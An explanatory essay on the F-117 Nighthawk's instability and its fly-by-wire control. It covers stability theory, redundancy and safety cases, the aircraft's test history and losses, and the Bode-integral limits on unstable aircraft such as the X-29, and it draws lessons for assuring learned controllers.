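# The F-117's dependence on fly-by-wire control, and what it implies for safety cases for learned controllers

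## Stability, fly-by-wire and safety cases

The Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk was an American attack aircraft shaped to evade radar. Accounts of the aircraft describe the resulting airframe as unstable in pitch, roll and yaw, so it was safe only while computers continuously corrected its flight. This raises the question of what builders must show about a control system when a machine is safe only while that system runs, and whether they can show it if the system was trained on data.

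Safety cases for learned controllers have become a practical concern because cars, drones and robots now carry learned components inside their control loops. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as regaining "engineering control" over systems whose behaviour nobody can completely specify. Aircraft such as the F-117 came to depend on fly-by-wire control decades earlier, using control rules that engineers wrote by hand.

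### Stable and unstable airframes

An aircraft rotates about its centre of gravity, the point at which its weight effectively acts. Pitch moves the nose up or down, roll drops one wing and lifts the other, and yaw swings the nose left or right. A gust can start any of these motions. Stability describes how the aircraft then moves if nobody touches the controls.

Static stability describes an aircraft's first reaction to a disturbance such as a gust. According to the pilots' handbook of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an aircraft with positive static stability starts back towards its original attitude, one with neutral static stability stays in its new attitude, and one with negative static stability keeps moving away. Dynamic stability describes the whole motion that follows. An aircraft that starts back but overshoots, then swings up and down in ever larger arcs, is statically stable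 but dynamically unstable. An aircraft that lacks static stability also lacks dynamic stability, according to *Aircraft Stability & Control*, a university textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle. An unstable airframe therefore moves further from its flight condition after a disturbance unless something corrects it.

An aircraft's stability in pitch depends on whether its centre of gravity lies ahead of or behind its neutral point, where the extra lift effectively acts when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) changes a little. Suppose a gust lifts the nose, increasing the angle of attack and therefore the lift. If the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, the extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity, raising the tail and bringing the nose back down. If the centre of gravity is behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose higher, which produces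 still more lift. Engineers call the distance between the two points the static margin. Many explanations use the centre of pressure, where the total lift acts, instead of the neutral point. The centre of pressure moves as the angle of attack changes, so the neutral point is a steadier reference.

The equations for a statically unstable aircraft look very much like those for a stick standing upright on an open palm. A stick hanging from the fingers swings back when knocked, but an upright one falls, and it falls faster the further it leans. The control engineer Gunter Stein used the upright stick for this reason in a 1989 lecture, later printed as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). If all the mass is at the top of a stick of length L, a small lean soon grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time, p = √(g/L) and g is the acceleration of gravity. The time to double, which is how long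 an uncorrected disturbance takes to grow to twice its size, is then about 0.69/p. This is 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.11 seconds for one a quarter as long, which most people drop.

The rate of divergence matters more than whether an aircraft is unstable. Many ordinary light aircraft have a slow spiral instability. After a gust, the bank angle slowly steepens and the nose drops until the pilot levels the wings. The FAA notes that this divergence is usually so gradual that pilots control it without difficulty, and that it explains why nobody can fly such an aircraft hands-off indefinitely. A slow divergence gives pilots time to act, but only if they are watching. A pilot who has lost sight of the horizon may notice the spiral late and pull back on the stick, which tightens the turn. The FAA suspects that botched recoveries of this kind have killed more people in general aviation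 than anything else.

Designers accept faster instabilities in exchange for other benefits. On a conventional stable aircraft, the tail pushes down to balance the wing, so the wing must carry that load as well as the tail's weight. Stein explains that relaxing the stability reduces both loads. It can also make the aircraft quicker to manoeuvre. On the F-117, the benefit was a small radar signature.

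### From sensor to control surface

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a system's state, comparing it with the desired state, and acting on the difference. Someone balancing a stick does this by watching the lean and moving their hand. In fly-by-wire flight control, computers do it by turning pilot commands and sensor readings into electrical commands to the control surfaces, the hinged or pivoting panels that steer the aircraft.

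When a gust starts to lift the nose, gyroscopes register the rotation and accelerometers register the change in force. The flight computer reads those signals along with the position of the pilot's stick, which it treats as a request for a certain response. It then applies the control law, the rule that turns readings and commands into surface movements. The computer sends an electrical signal to an actuator, usually a hydraulic ram, which moves the surface. The airflow over the surface pushes the nose down, and the sensors pick up the result. On the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, the computers ran this loop 80 times a second.

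For the stick, a control law fits on one line. Write θ for the lean, θ′ for how fast the lean is changing and θ″ for its acceleration. Left alone, a small lean obeys θ″ = p²θ. Let the controller push back with strength k₁θ + k₂θ′, and the motion becomes

θ″ + k₂θ′ + (k₁ − p²)θ = 0.

Small leans die away exactly when k₁ is larger than p² and k₂ is larger than zero. The push has to outweigh the tipping, and part of it has to oppose the motion. Anyone can check a proposed pair of numbers against these two conditions, and the check covers every small lean. A real flight control law has many more terms, along with delays and limits on how far and how fast the surfaces move, but an engineer included each term for a reason they can state.

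A learned controller also follows a rule, but the rule comes from training. A typical set-up runs a neural network in a simulator, scores how well it holds the commanded attitude, and adjusts the network's numbers until the score stops improving. The finished network may balance the stick well, but it contains no k₁ or k₂ to look up. Thousands of numbers jointly determine how hard it pushes back, and the push may be strong at one lean and weak at a slightly different one. Zheng and colleagues describe such components as opaque and data-driven, and argue that they undermine assumptions software engineers rely on, such as having explicit specifications and being able to check correctness independently.

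Fly-by-wire and unstable airframes were introduced separately. On 25 May 1972 the NASA pilot Gary Krier took off from Edwards Air Force Base in an F-8 fighter whose control surfaces were operated through a computer from the Apollo programme. *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000) recounts that the airframe was a conventional one from 1958, but the F-8 became the first digital fly-by-wire aircraft to operate without a mechanical backup, although it carried a second, analogue electronic system in three copies. The foreword credits the project with giving industry the confidence to build its own digital systems, and lists the F-117 among the aircraft that later flew with them.

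Engineers call the control loop of an unstable airframe flight critical. Stein translates the term as "if the controller fails, you eject or you die."

### Failure, redundancy and the safety case

Engineers begin by listing a control system's failure modes, the particular ways in which each part can stop doing its job. For example, a gyroscope can freeze at its last reading, a computer can halt, or an actuator can drive its surface to the end of its travel. Stein estimated that even the best electronic equipment of the time failed once in every thousand to ten thousand operating hours. That is too often for an unstable aircraft to depend safely on a single device.

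The usual remedy is redundancy, which means carrying extra copies of a part so that the system can keep working if one fails. In flight control, each copy is a channel, a complete chain of sensing and computing, and a voting scheme excludes any channel that disagrees with the others. Voting does little against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels or makes them produce wrong outputs at the same time. The standard example is a mistake in software that every channel runs.

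In British military aviation, a safety case documents why measures such as listing failures and adding channels support the conclusion that an aircraft is safe, which the measures do not show on their own. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The claim might be that loss of pitch stabilisation is acceptably unlikely at stated speeds, heights and loadings. The evidence would include stability calculations, component failure records and flight tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance by splitting the claim into smaller ones about the control law, the hardware and the faults that channels might share.

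The manual cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that argument without evidence is unfounded, and evidence without argument is unexplained. It also cites a comparison by Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. He likened the system's owner to a defence lawyer who must persuade a jury that the exhibits support the case, except that the system is presumed unsafe until its owner proves otherwise.

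Kelly also holds that a safety argument must state the context of use. For a hand-written control law, that context is the range of flight conditions over which the engineers worked out its behaviour. For a learned controller, it must also cover how the training conditions relate to those in service, because much of the evidence for safety is good behaviour under the training conditions.

### Continuous control and protection

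How much a safety case has to prove depends on what happens when the function stops. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety (the engineering of safety functions performed by electrical and electronic systems), includes a distinction for this. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reprints a plain explanation of the distinction by the standard's publisher.

A protective function matters only when a hazardous demand arises. For example, an emergency shutdown system has no effect on a chemical plant until something else goes wrong. If it fails during normal operation, production continues and nobody is hurt. A continuous control function must act all the time, so losing it is itself dangerous. Fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's surfaces is one of the publisher's examples.

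For a protective function that is rarely called upon, engineers use the average probability that it fails on demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the target for this probability as h/d, where h is the tolerable rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. A continuous function has no demand rate to divide by, so engineers use its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

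The same component can lead to very different accident rates depending on whether it is needed occasionally or continuously. Consider a hypothetical electronic box that fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If it serves as a plant's emergency shutdown, is tested every month and is needed once in ten years, a fault stays hidden for half a month on average. The box is therefore out of action about 3.7 per cent of the time, and an accident happens roughly once in 270 years. If the same box is the only thing stabilising a machine that runs day and night, an accident happens after 14 months on average.

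A safety function can act often and still be an on-demand function rather than a continuous one. The 2010 edition of the standard has a "high demand" mode for functions that act only on demand but more than once a year, and Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists this mode separately from the continuous mode. A filter that inspects every message passing through a computer system runs constantly, but if it stops, no harm follows until a harmful message arrives.

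The same equipment can also change category during a flight. According to Stein, the Airbus A320, a fly-by-wire airliner with a stable airframe, can keep cruising after its electronic connections fail, and its crew can land it with a mechanical trim system of limited power. But losing all control functions just before touchdown in an automatic landing could well be catastrophic. An unstable aircraft needs its computers even in cruise.

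### Two senses of "cannot be fully specified"

People often say that a learned system cannot be fully specified. They may mean either of two things, and the kind of evidence that could help depends on which one they mean.

The requirement for a learned controller that stabilises an aircraft in pitch is clear, but the controller itself is opaque. Engineers can specify that after a gust of a given strength the nose must return to within so many degrees in so many seconds, and an examiner can pass or fail any test flight on that basis. But the examiner can't understand the controller's workings as the stick's designer could, who covered every small lean with two inequalities. The missing assurance has to come from tests, mathematical analysis of the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, or a monitor that checks the controller in operation.

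In the other sense, nobody can write the requirement down. Zheng and colleagues give the examples "maintain a safe distance" and "select a safe landing site", which become precise only once someone has spelled out the context, the uncertainties and the assumptions about the surroundings. Conventional software has the same problem. If a programmer wrote a thousand lines of readable code to select a landing site, a reviewer could understand every line and still have no requirement to check the code against. This problem is also more damaging because, as Zheng and colleagues observe, formal verification needs properties to verify, testing needs criteria, and a runtime monitor needs conditions it can detect, so a missing requirement weakens all three.

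Undefined tasks and opaque controllers often occur together, because a task that nobody can define is a natural candidate for learning from examples. They can also occur separately, and ordinary safety practice handles them very differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole system, work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for each component. This procedure can produce numerical requirements for a pitch stabiliser even if the network that has to meet them is opaque. If the system requirement is only "land somewhere safe", the component requirements will be vague too.

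The boundary between the two senses can move. The demands of supersonic flight led engineers to write formal standards for how an aircraft should handle, even though handling can seem a matter of pilots' taste. Embry-Riddle traces these standards to the American military specification MIL-F-8785. Developers of a learned stabiliser could start from them, whereas developers of a learned system for picking landing sites would still have to write most of their own.

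## How the F-117 was shaped, controlled and tested

### A shape chosen for radar

A radar detects an aircraft from the energy it reflects back to the antenna. A flat metal panel reflects radar roughly as a mirror reflects light, so a panel tilted away from the antenna sends most of the energy elsewhere. A rounded surface nearly always has some patch that faces the antenna squarely. *Nighthawk Memories* (Rhodes, 2008) collects accounts from people who worked on the F-117, including Denys Overholser, the Lockheed mathematician whose calculations led to its shape. Overholser advised the designers to use as few flat panels as possible, tilt them, and sweep their edges away from the radar's line of sight.

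Flat panels were also the only kind of surface whose radar reflection Lockheed could calculate. According to Rich and Janos's *Skunk Works*, Overholser found the method in a translated Soviet paper by the radar researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev. He could divide an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles, calculate the reflection from each, and add up the results. The computers of 1975 lacked the memory for curved surfaces, which need far more calculation. In September of that year Lockheed measured the reflection from a ten-foot wooden model in a test chamber, and the result matched the prediction. The designers had in effect limited themselves to shapes they could analyse. The later B-2 bomber has rounded surfaces because its designers had more powerful computers.

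Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, the Skunk Works, gave the radar engineers first say over the design. Their calculations produced a bevelled diamond with no tail, which colleagues nicknamed the Hopeless Diamond. Lockheed turned the design into two small demonstrators, code-named Have Blue. The first flew in December 1977, and Lockheed developed the larger F-117 from them.

The shape had poor aerodynamics. An ordinary wing has a rounded front edge and smooth curves so that air follows its surface, but Have Blue's sharp edges made the air roll up into vortices, and the wing produced little lift for its drag. The wing's front edge was swept back 72.5 degrees and the aircraft had no flaps, according to Roadrunners Internationale, a group of veterans of the Nevada test site. Lockheed also left out afterburners to keep the aircraft cool. Rich and Janos recall that Have Blue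 weighed 12,000 pounds but needed almost as much runway as a loaded Boeing 727.

The instability had more to do with the size and position of the wings and tail. A tail steadies an aircraft as feathers steady an arrow, and a larger tail, or one further back, works better. Rich and Janos explain that computer control let the designers use small wings and short tails, and left the computers to deal with the unstable pitch and yaw. Have Blue's two fins leaned inwards above the engine exhaust. On the F-117, Lockheed moved them back so that they no longer sat directly over it. According to Holloman Air Force Base's *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*, this lengthened the fins' lever arm by 50 per cent, which would give a fin of the same size about 50 per cent more turning force on the nose.

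### From the nose probes to the tail fins

Four heated tubes project from the nose of the F-117. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) describes them as the source of the air data on which the flight-control computers depend. Each tube has several small openings, and the pressure rises at the openings that face the flow. If a gust swings the nose to the right, the air meets it partly from the left, and the pressure differs between the left and right openings. The computers use that difference to work out the sideslip angle, which is the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air. They work out the angle of attack from the difference between top and bottom. The tubes were hard to make stealthy because engineers could not coat the tips with radar-absorbing material. Alan Brown, the first F-117 programme manager, told the magazine that finding another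 solution took about three years.

Rate gyros measure how fast the nose is swinging. Each of the flight-control system's four channels combines this rate with the sideslip and the pilot's commands. Hydraulic actuators then pivot the two fins of the V-shaped tail to bring the nose back. If the gust has also disturbed pitch or roll, the elevons respond. These hinged panels along the back of the wing move together to change pitch and in opposite directions to change roll.

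The sideslip reading determines how hard the fins push the nose back, like the k₁ term in the control law for the upright stick. Feeding back the sideslip therefore has much the same effect as fitting a bigger fin. The gyro reading provides the part of the push that opposes the motion, like the k₂ term.

Lockheed used the F-16 fighter's flight-control computers to reduce cost and risk, but had to change the control law. *Development of an active fly-by-wire flight control system* describes the F-16's prototype as having relaxed stability only in pitch, while Have Blue needed artificial stability in other axes too. Rich and Janos therefore call the flight-control system the only specially designed part of Have Blue, although its computers and actuators came from other aircraft.

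The sources disagree about whether these computers were analogue or digital. An analogue computer represents each sensor reading as a voltage and applies the control law through circuits that amplify, add and filter. A digital computer converts the readings into numbers and runs a program. Code One (2008), Lockheed Martin's magazine, reports that the F-16 kept its original analogue flight controls until the Block 40/42 in the late 1980s. Have Blue first flew in 1977 and the F-117 in 1981, so the F-16 computers they borrowed were of an analogue design.

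Two sources suggest that the F-117 had digital flight control. The foreword to Tomayko's history of the F-8 project lists it among digital fly-by-wire aircraft, and Rich and Janos write of adapting the F-16's "computer program". But the dates are stronger evidence, so Have Blue and the first F-117s probably had analogue flight-control computers, unless Lockheed rebuilt them. Later F-117s may have differed. If the early aircraft were analogue, they offer little evidence about the safety of flight-control software, because circuits rather than software carried out their control law.

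### Two years in the simulator

Bob Loschke, Lockheed's chief flight-control engineer, worked on both aircraft. For Have Blue, he adapted the F-16's control system, tried it on a simulator and kept modifying it until the simulated aircraft was steady enough. Bill Park, the test pilot, then practised in the simulator for five weeks before the first flight.

The F-117 took longer. Hal Farley, the Lockheed pilot who would fly it first, told Rhodes that the work took two years and hundreds of hours in the simulator. Engineers measured the forces on scale models in a wind tunnel, and Loschke put the data into the simulator. Pilots flew the simulated aircraft and judged how it handled, and then the team repeated the cycle. This let the team find a bad control law without risking an aircraft. However, it could not reveal a mistake in the wind-tunnel data, because the simulator used those data to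 calculate how the aircraft would fly.

The team next took the control law to Calspan, a research company in Buffalo, New York, which operated the NT-33, a variable-stability jet whose control system could make it respond like a different aircraft. Farley and his colleague Dave Ferguson flew it with Calspan's pilot, Rogers Smith, to feel how the F-117 was predicted to handle. They also altered the control law to find the corners of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and angles in which an aircraft can fly) and to see how well they could cope if stability was worse than expected. Farley called the experience very valuable. The flights were based on Lockheed's predictions, so they could not test whether those predictions were right, but flying with degraded stability gave the pilots practice in case they were wrong.

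Dick Cantrell, the head of aerodynamics, used a much cruder experiment to see what would happen if the F-117 exceeded its maximum angle of attack. He built a catapult in the rafters of an assembly building in Burbank, California, launched a scale model across the hangar, filmed it and caught it in a net. Once past the limit, the model tumbled end over end. The pilots watched "with some trepidation", Farley recalled. The film showed them the edge of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the available control power can still bring the aircraft back. Outside that region, adjusting the control law does not help because the control surfaces cannot produce enough force.

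### The first flight

Farley took off from Groom Lake, Nevada, at six in the morning on 18 June 1981. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* names Bill Park as the pilot, almost certainly by mistake. Farley describes the flight in the first person, Ferguson remembers Park choosing Farley for it, and Park had given up test flying after a head injury in 1978.

Lockheed had prepared cautiously. Farley had sat in the cockpit for all the ground tests and engine runs, and had made taxi runs fast enough to lift the nose wheel. He had kept in practice by flying the F-111, F-15 and F-16. The team chose to fly at dawn because the air would be smoother. Engineers had put lead ballast in the nose to make the aircraft more stable and less dependent on its fly-by-wire system, according to The War Zone's *Test Pilot Recounts F-117’s Wobbly First Flight*. The weight moved the centre of gravity forward,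 towards the stable side of the neutral point.

Farley took off with the angle-of-attack and sideslip sensors disabled, intending to switch them on once he had gained some height. He does not say why, but a plausible reason is that nobody had yet checked the probes in flight, and a false reading close to the ground could have made the computers move the control surfaces the wrong way.

Just after lift-off the nose began to yaw considerably. Farley tried to correct it, but the yawing grew worse. He switched on the yaw sensor, and the aircraft "stiffened up and felt normal", he told Rhodes. Ferguson looked the F-117 over from the chase aircraft, and Farley continued.

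The remaining surprises were less serious. Early in the climb Farley heard a bang, which was the engine intake's extra air doors slamming shut. At 15,000 feet a canopy warning light came on. This worried him because the canopy was also the windscreen, but the cause was a badly adjusted switch. As he prepared for the planned test manoeuvres, Dick Burton, the test director, told him that tailpipe temperatures were approaching their limits. Farley turned back, tried some gentle manoeuvres in pitch, roll and yaw on the way, and landed. The landing gear had stayed down throughout. He missed the party afterwards to write his report while he remembered the details.

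Farley concluded that directional stability, the tendency of the nose to turn back into the oncoming air, "wasn't as great as anticipated". The engineers had planned to leave the sideslip sensor off for the first part of the climb, so they evidently expected the tail to keep the nose reasonably straight without it. Two years of simulation had not exposed the error, because the simulator used the same prediction, but it appeared within a few seconds of flight. According to Holloman Air Force Base, later F-117s had larger tails for better control, which fits what Farley found.

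The control law worked even though its designers had slightly misjudged the aircraft. Feedback can tolerate such errors because it responds to the measured sideslip, whatever the cause, and does not need an exact prediction. This tolerance has limits. In the stick example, setting k₁ well above the expected p² leaves room for the true p² to be somewhat larger, and the designer can calculate how much larger.

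A learned controller trained only in Lockheed's simulator would have trained on the same overestimate of yaw stability. It might also have coped, especially if its developers had trained it on a range of weaker stabilities, much as Farley and Ferguson practised with degraded stability in the NT-33. But they would have to think of varying yaw stability, and they would have to measure the controller's margin.

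Lockheed expanded the flight envelope in small steps after that first flight. Jon Beesley, an Air Force test pilot on the programme, remembered fifteen to twenty flights a week. Ferguson flew stalls, hard landings and tests at high angles of attack. Lockheed had drawn up 48 test plans, but after eight or nine months it concluded that it could not complete them all and still put the aircraft into service early. The Air Force and the test team switched to a shorter programme covering initial needs such as daytime training, refuelling and basic weapons. The F-117 entered service in October 1983. Richard Silz of the Skunk Works told an engineering meeting in 1992 that the test team was only then finishing the last reports on the original plans.

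### How unstable the aircraft was

The claim that the F-117 is unstable in all three axes seems to have started as a description of its predecessor, Have Blue. Rich and Janos write that Have Blue would be "unstable in all three axes", which they call a dubious first, and Roadrunners Internationale describes it the same way. *This GE-Powered Stealth Aircraft Still Awes Aviation Enthusiasts 40 Years Later* (Massie, 2021), published by the maker of the F-117's engines, applies the description to the F-117. Yet Rich and Janos mention only pitch and yaw when they explain what the computers had to correct.

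Findings about Have Blue may not apply to the F-117. Lockheed had moved the fins back and later enlarged them, and both changes increase stability in yaw. Stability also varies with the angle of attack, the speed and the position of the centre of gravity, which is why lead in the nose was useful. Farley complained that directional stability was less than anticipated, which suggests that the engineers expected some, at least at take-off. The worsening yaw suggests that the aircraft had too little or none.

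The claim is vaguest for roll. In pitch and yaw, the oncoming air can push a disturbed nose back towards its old position. Banking alone creates no such push, because the air meets both wings in the same way until the aircraft starts to slip sideways. Engineers therefore ask whether the sideslip rolls the wings level. In many light aircraft it does so too weakly, which causes their slow spiral instability. "Unstable in roll" could mean only this slow instability, or a rapid divergence that only a computer can correct.

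The evidence supports the claims that Have Blue was unstable in pitch and yaw, and that the F-117 needed artificial stability in at least some conditions. The description of instability in "all three axes" is repeated without published numbers. Settling whether it is accurate would take a static margin or a time to double for each axis at stated speeds and loadings, and neither Rich's description nor Farley's includes such figures. The most promising source is *Have Blue and the F-117A* (Aronstein and Piccirillo, 1997), a book-length case study based mostly on material that was once highly classified.

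People also often say that the F-117 cannot fly without its computers. Rich and Janos say that Have Blue could not even have taxied straight without them. This is true of the whole system for two separate reasons. The computers stabilise the aircraft, and they are also the only link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Even a perfectly stable aircraft with no other link would be impossible to steer if its computers stopped, although it might glide steadily for a while.

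Farley's flight shows that the aircraft could briefly do without part of the system. He had neither angle-of-attack nor sideslip feedback at take-off, and Luftfahrt-History's *1981* quotes him as saying that not all the computers were on during the flight. The yaw grew far more slowly than a short stick falls, so he had time to notice it, try to correct it, decide that he was failing and turn on a sensor. We can infer little from this about pitch, where the ballast was helping and the divergence may have been faster.

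Park estimated that if both of Have Blue's engines stopped, he would have two seconds before the aircraft spun out of control. This is the closest thing to a published figure for how quickly a pilot would lose control, but it is a pilot's recollection of an emergency, not a measurement of how long a disturbance takes to double. It suggests that a pilot who lost the whole control system would have time to eject and do little else.

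### Losses by cause

Both Have Blue aircraft crashed. In May 1978 Park was about to touch down when his aircraft dropped on one side and hit the runway hard enough to bend its landing gear. He took off again, could not get the right wheel down, and ejected when one engine ran out of fuel. His account does not explain why the aircraft dropped.

The second Have Blue was lost in July 1979, and this time the control system was involved. A loose clamp had let hot exhaust into an engine compartment, where it damaged the hydraulic lines. Ken Dyson, the pilot, saw two hydraulic warning lights about 35 miles from base. He knew the aircraft would be unstable without hydraulic power, and he ejected as it began to pitch violently up and down. The control law and the computers may have been working correctly, but without hydraulic power they could not move the control surfaces.

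Air & Space Forces Magazine traces only one F-117 crash to the control system, the 1982 loss of an aircraft with crosswired gyros. As in the second Have Blue accident, the fault was in the equipment connecting the control law to the aircraft. A safety case focused on the control law would have missed both faults, whether engineers had written the law or a network had learned it.

The F-117 also had structural failures. In 1985 one of its fins fluttered, vibrating with increasing force in the airflow, and broke off during a weapons test. The pilot, Beesley, managed to land, and engineers fixed the problem and cleared the aircraft to fly in those conditions again. In September 1997 another F-117 lost part of its left wing at an air show in Maryland, and the pilot ejected.

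Enemy fire destroyed one F-117, which a Yugoslav missile crew shot down on 27 March 1999 during NATO's air campaign. The explosion left the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected and was rescued.

Two pilots died in crashes in July 1986 and October 1987, and the Air Force found that spatial disorientation had played a role in both. A disoriented pilot has lost track of which way is up. This is a particular danger at night, when F-117 pilots did most of their flying. Squadron Leader Chris Topham, a British exchange pilot whose 1991 account appears in Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013), described having to abandon his senses and rely on instruments. Stabilisation doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because the computers can hold the aircraft steady and carry out the pilot's commands even as he flies it into the ground.

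The Air Force responded with an automatic recovery system, which reached its squadrons in late 1990. A disoriented pilot could activate it, and the autopilot would use the flight controls and throttle to return the aircraft to straight and level flight. This function was protective, unlike stabilisation, but it relied on the stabilising system to carry out its manoeuvres. Silz said in 1992 that Lockheed knew of nobody who had used it in a real emergency, though pilots might not have admitted to doing so.

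## How much instability a controller can manage

People usually describe the F-117 as unstable without giving a rate of divergence. A one-variable model shows what an engineer could learn from that rate, and what else they would need to know to decide whether any controller, hand-written or learned, could hold an aircraft steady.

### One variable and a limited control

Let x be an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight condition, such as an unwanted change in angle of attack, and let u be the deflection of the control surface. Suppose that

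dx/dt = ax + bu, where u must stay between −U and U.

The term ax represents the instability, which makes a deviation grow faster as it gets larger. Engineers call the coefficient a the unstable pole and quote it in radians per second. The number b is how strongly the surface acts, and U is the limit of the surface's travel.

Without control, x grows exponentially at rate a, just as the upright stick's lean grew at rate p. Any deviation doubles every ln 2 / a seconds, and an outage of T seconds multiplies it by e^(aT). If a is 6 per second, the deviation doubles in about 0.12 seconds.

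Suppose the controller is working and x is positive. The strongest possible correction is u = −U, which makes x change at the rate ax − bU. This rate is negative only if x is smaller than bU/a. The same argument applies to negative x, so the recoverable region is |x| < bU/a. Beyond it, the deviation keeps growing even with the surface fully deflected. With a = 6, a deviation that starts at a fifth of the limit reaches it in 0.27 seconds without control.

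Recovery is slower near the limit because cancelling the instability uses most of the control power. Full deflection returns x to zero in 0.04 seconds from a fifth of the limit, but takes 0.38 seconds from nine-tenths of it.

An outage shrinks the recoverable region. The controller can recover afterwards only if the deviation at the start of the outage is smaller than bU/a divided by e^(aT). The table gives the share of the region that remains.

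| Length of outage | Share left if a = 3 | Share left if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 86% | 74% |
| 0.1 s | 74% | 55% |
| 0.2 s | 55% | 30% |
| 0.5 s | 22% | 5% |

The same arithmetic limits how long a switch to a backup controller may take.

Real aircraft have less room to recover than the model suggests, because their control surfaces must also balance the aircraft in steady flight and carry out the pilot's commands. Takahashi (2025), in *Design Challenges Faced by Actively Stabilized High-Performance Aircraft*, suggests about 25 per cent of the available control power as a reasonable target for artificial stabilisation, based on his understanding of production aircraft. If a controller could use only that quarter, the recoverable region would be a quarter as wide, and the deviation that took 0.27 seconds to reach the limit would reach it in 0.04 seconds.

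In the model, the surface also reaches full deflection instantly. If the surface takes τ seconds to travel from neutral to its stop, the recoverable region shrinks to (1 − e^(−aτ))/(aτ) of its original size. With a = 6 and a travel time of a third of a second, 43 per cent remains.

These results hold however the controller chooses u. The actuator limits how far and how fast any controller can move the surface, so the largest possible recoverable region is the same for a neural network as for a one-line control law, though a poor controller will recover from only part of it.

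### What feedback costs

Staying inside the recoverable region is a minimum. A controller must also keep everyday disturbances small, and here a second limit applies.

Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. At each frequency ω, the sensitivity S(jω) compares the size of the error with feedback to its size without. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect of a disturbance at that frequency, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. The American engineer Hendrik Bode showed in 1945 that these gains and losses balance for a stable system. The later version for unstable systems is

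∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

The logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total. For a stable system the total is zero, so any reduction in the logarithm at some frequencies is matched by an equal increase at others. The total is positive for an unstable system, which means the increases outweigh the reductions. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

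Stein argues that the dirt can't be spread so thinly over the infinite range of frequencies that it stops mattering. The loop would have to respond precisely even to very fast oscillations, and hardware can't do that. Actuators lag, the fuselage bends and computers sample at intervals. He calls the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, and nearly all the dirt has to fit below it.

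### The X-29

The X-29's designers wanted a slight instability at supersonic speed, where it would reduce drag. The point where a wing's lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the instability became violent at subsonic speed. The unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, about the same as for a one-foot stick balanced upright.

Stein looked for the tightest limit on bandwidth. He put the limit at 120 radians per second or more for the sensors, about 100 for the airflow's response, about 70 for the actuators, and about 40 for both the fuselage and the computers. He therefore took Ωₐ as 40.

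He then assumed the most favourable plausible shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, below which the aircraft should respond well, stays flat at its peak M as far as Ωₐ, and equals 1 from there on. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the smallest possible peak is about 1.75.

The peak determines how much error in the loop the aircraft can tolerate. Engineers usually express this tolerance as a phase margin, the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, measured in degrees of one oscillation. The American military specification requires a phase margin of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle. It also requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, so the loop must stay stable if its response is twice or half as strong as intended. Stein's realisable control loop with nearly his ideal shape had a phase margin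 of 35 degrees at best.

Several design teams had already used automated design methods to look for a controller that met the specification, without finding one. Stein recalls heated arguments before everyone accepted that the limits were real. The X-29 flew only because it was allowed to fall short of the specification. Engineers measured its margins in flight, and the results closely matched Stein's calculation. The aircraft then completed 374 test flights without an accident.

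In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, the NASA engineer Jared Grauer rechecked this analysis with detailed models of the aircraft. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the model of the main control system had an unstable pole of 5.1 and a phase margin of 35 degrees. At the frequency where that margin applies, 35 degrees corresponds to 43 milliseconds of extra delay, and the required 45 degrees would have allowed 55. A neural network that took 43 milliseconds longer to compute than the original control law would therefore have used up the whole margin, however good its outputs were.

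Grauer also found two weaknesses in Stein's argument, one of which is that a given peak guarantees only a minimum phase margin. A particular loop can have more, so a peak of 1.75 does not by itself prove that 45 degrees was out of reach. The flight measurements and the failure of several teams are better evidence that it was.

The other weakness concerns the available bandwidth. Grauer agreed with the value of 40 radians per second but not with the reasons for it. The structural vibrations began at about 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough. The main constraint was an actuator that began to lag at about 20. The designers partly offset this lag with lead compensation, which makes a controller respond to how fast a signal is changing as well as to its current value.

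For the X-29's backup control system, Grauer estimated an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second before adding the sensor and filters, 16 after adding them, and 40 after also adding lead compensation. Bode's integral was 9.587 in all three cases. A better control law can evidently increase the available bandwidth, which Stein had treated as a property of the hardware alone.

### The X-59

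NASA and Lockheed Martin built the X-59 to fly faster than sound with a quieter boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1 radians per second, half the X-29's, so a deviation takes 0.22 seconds to double. Both aircraft use the same type of tail actuator, which came from the F-16.

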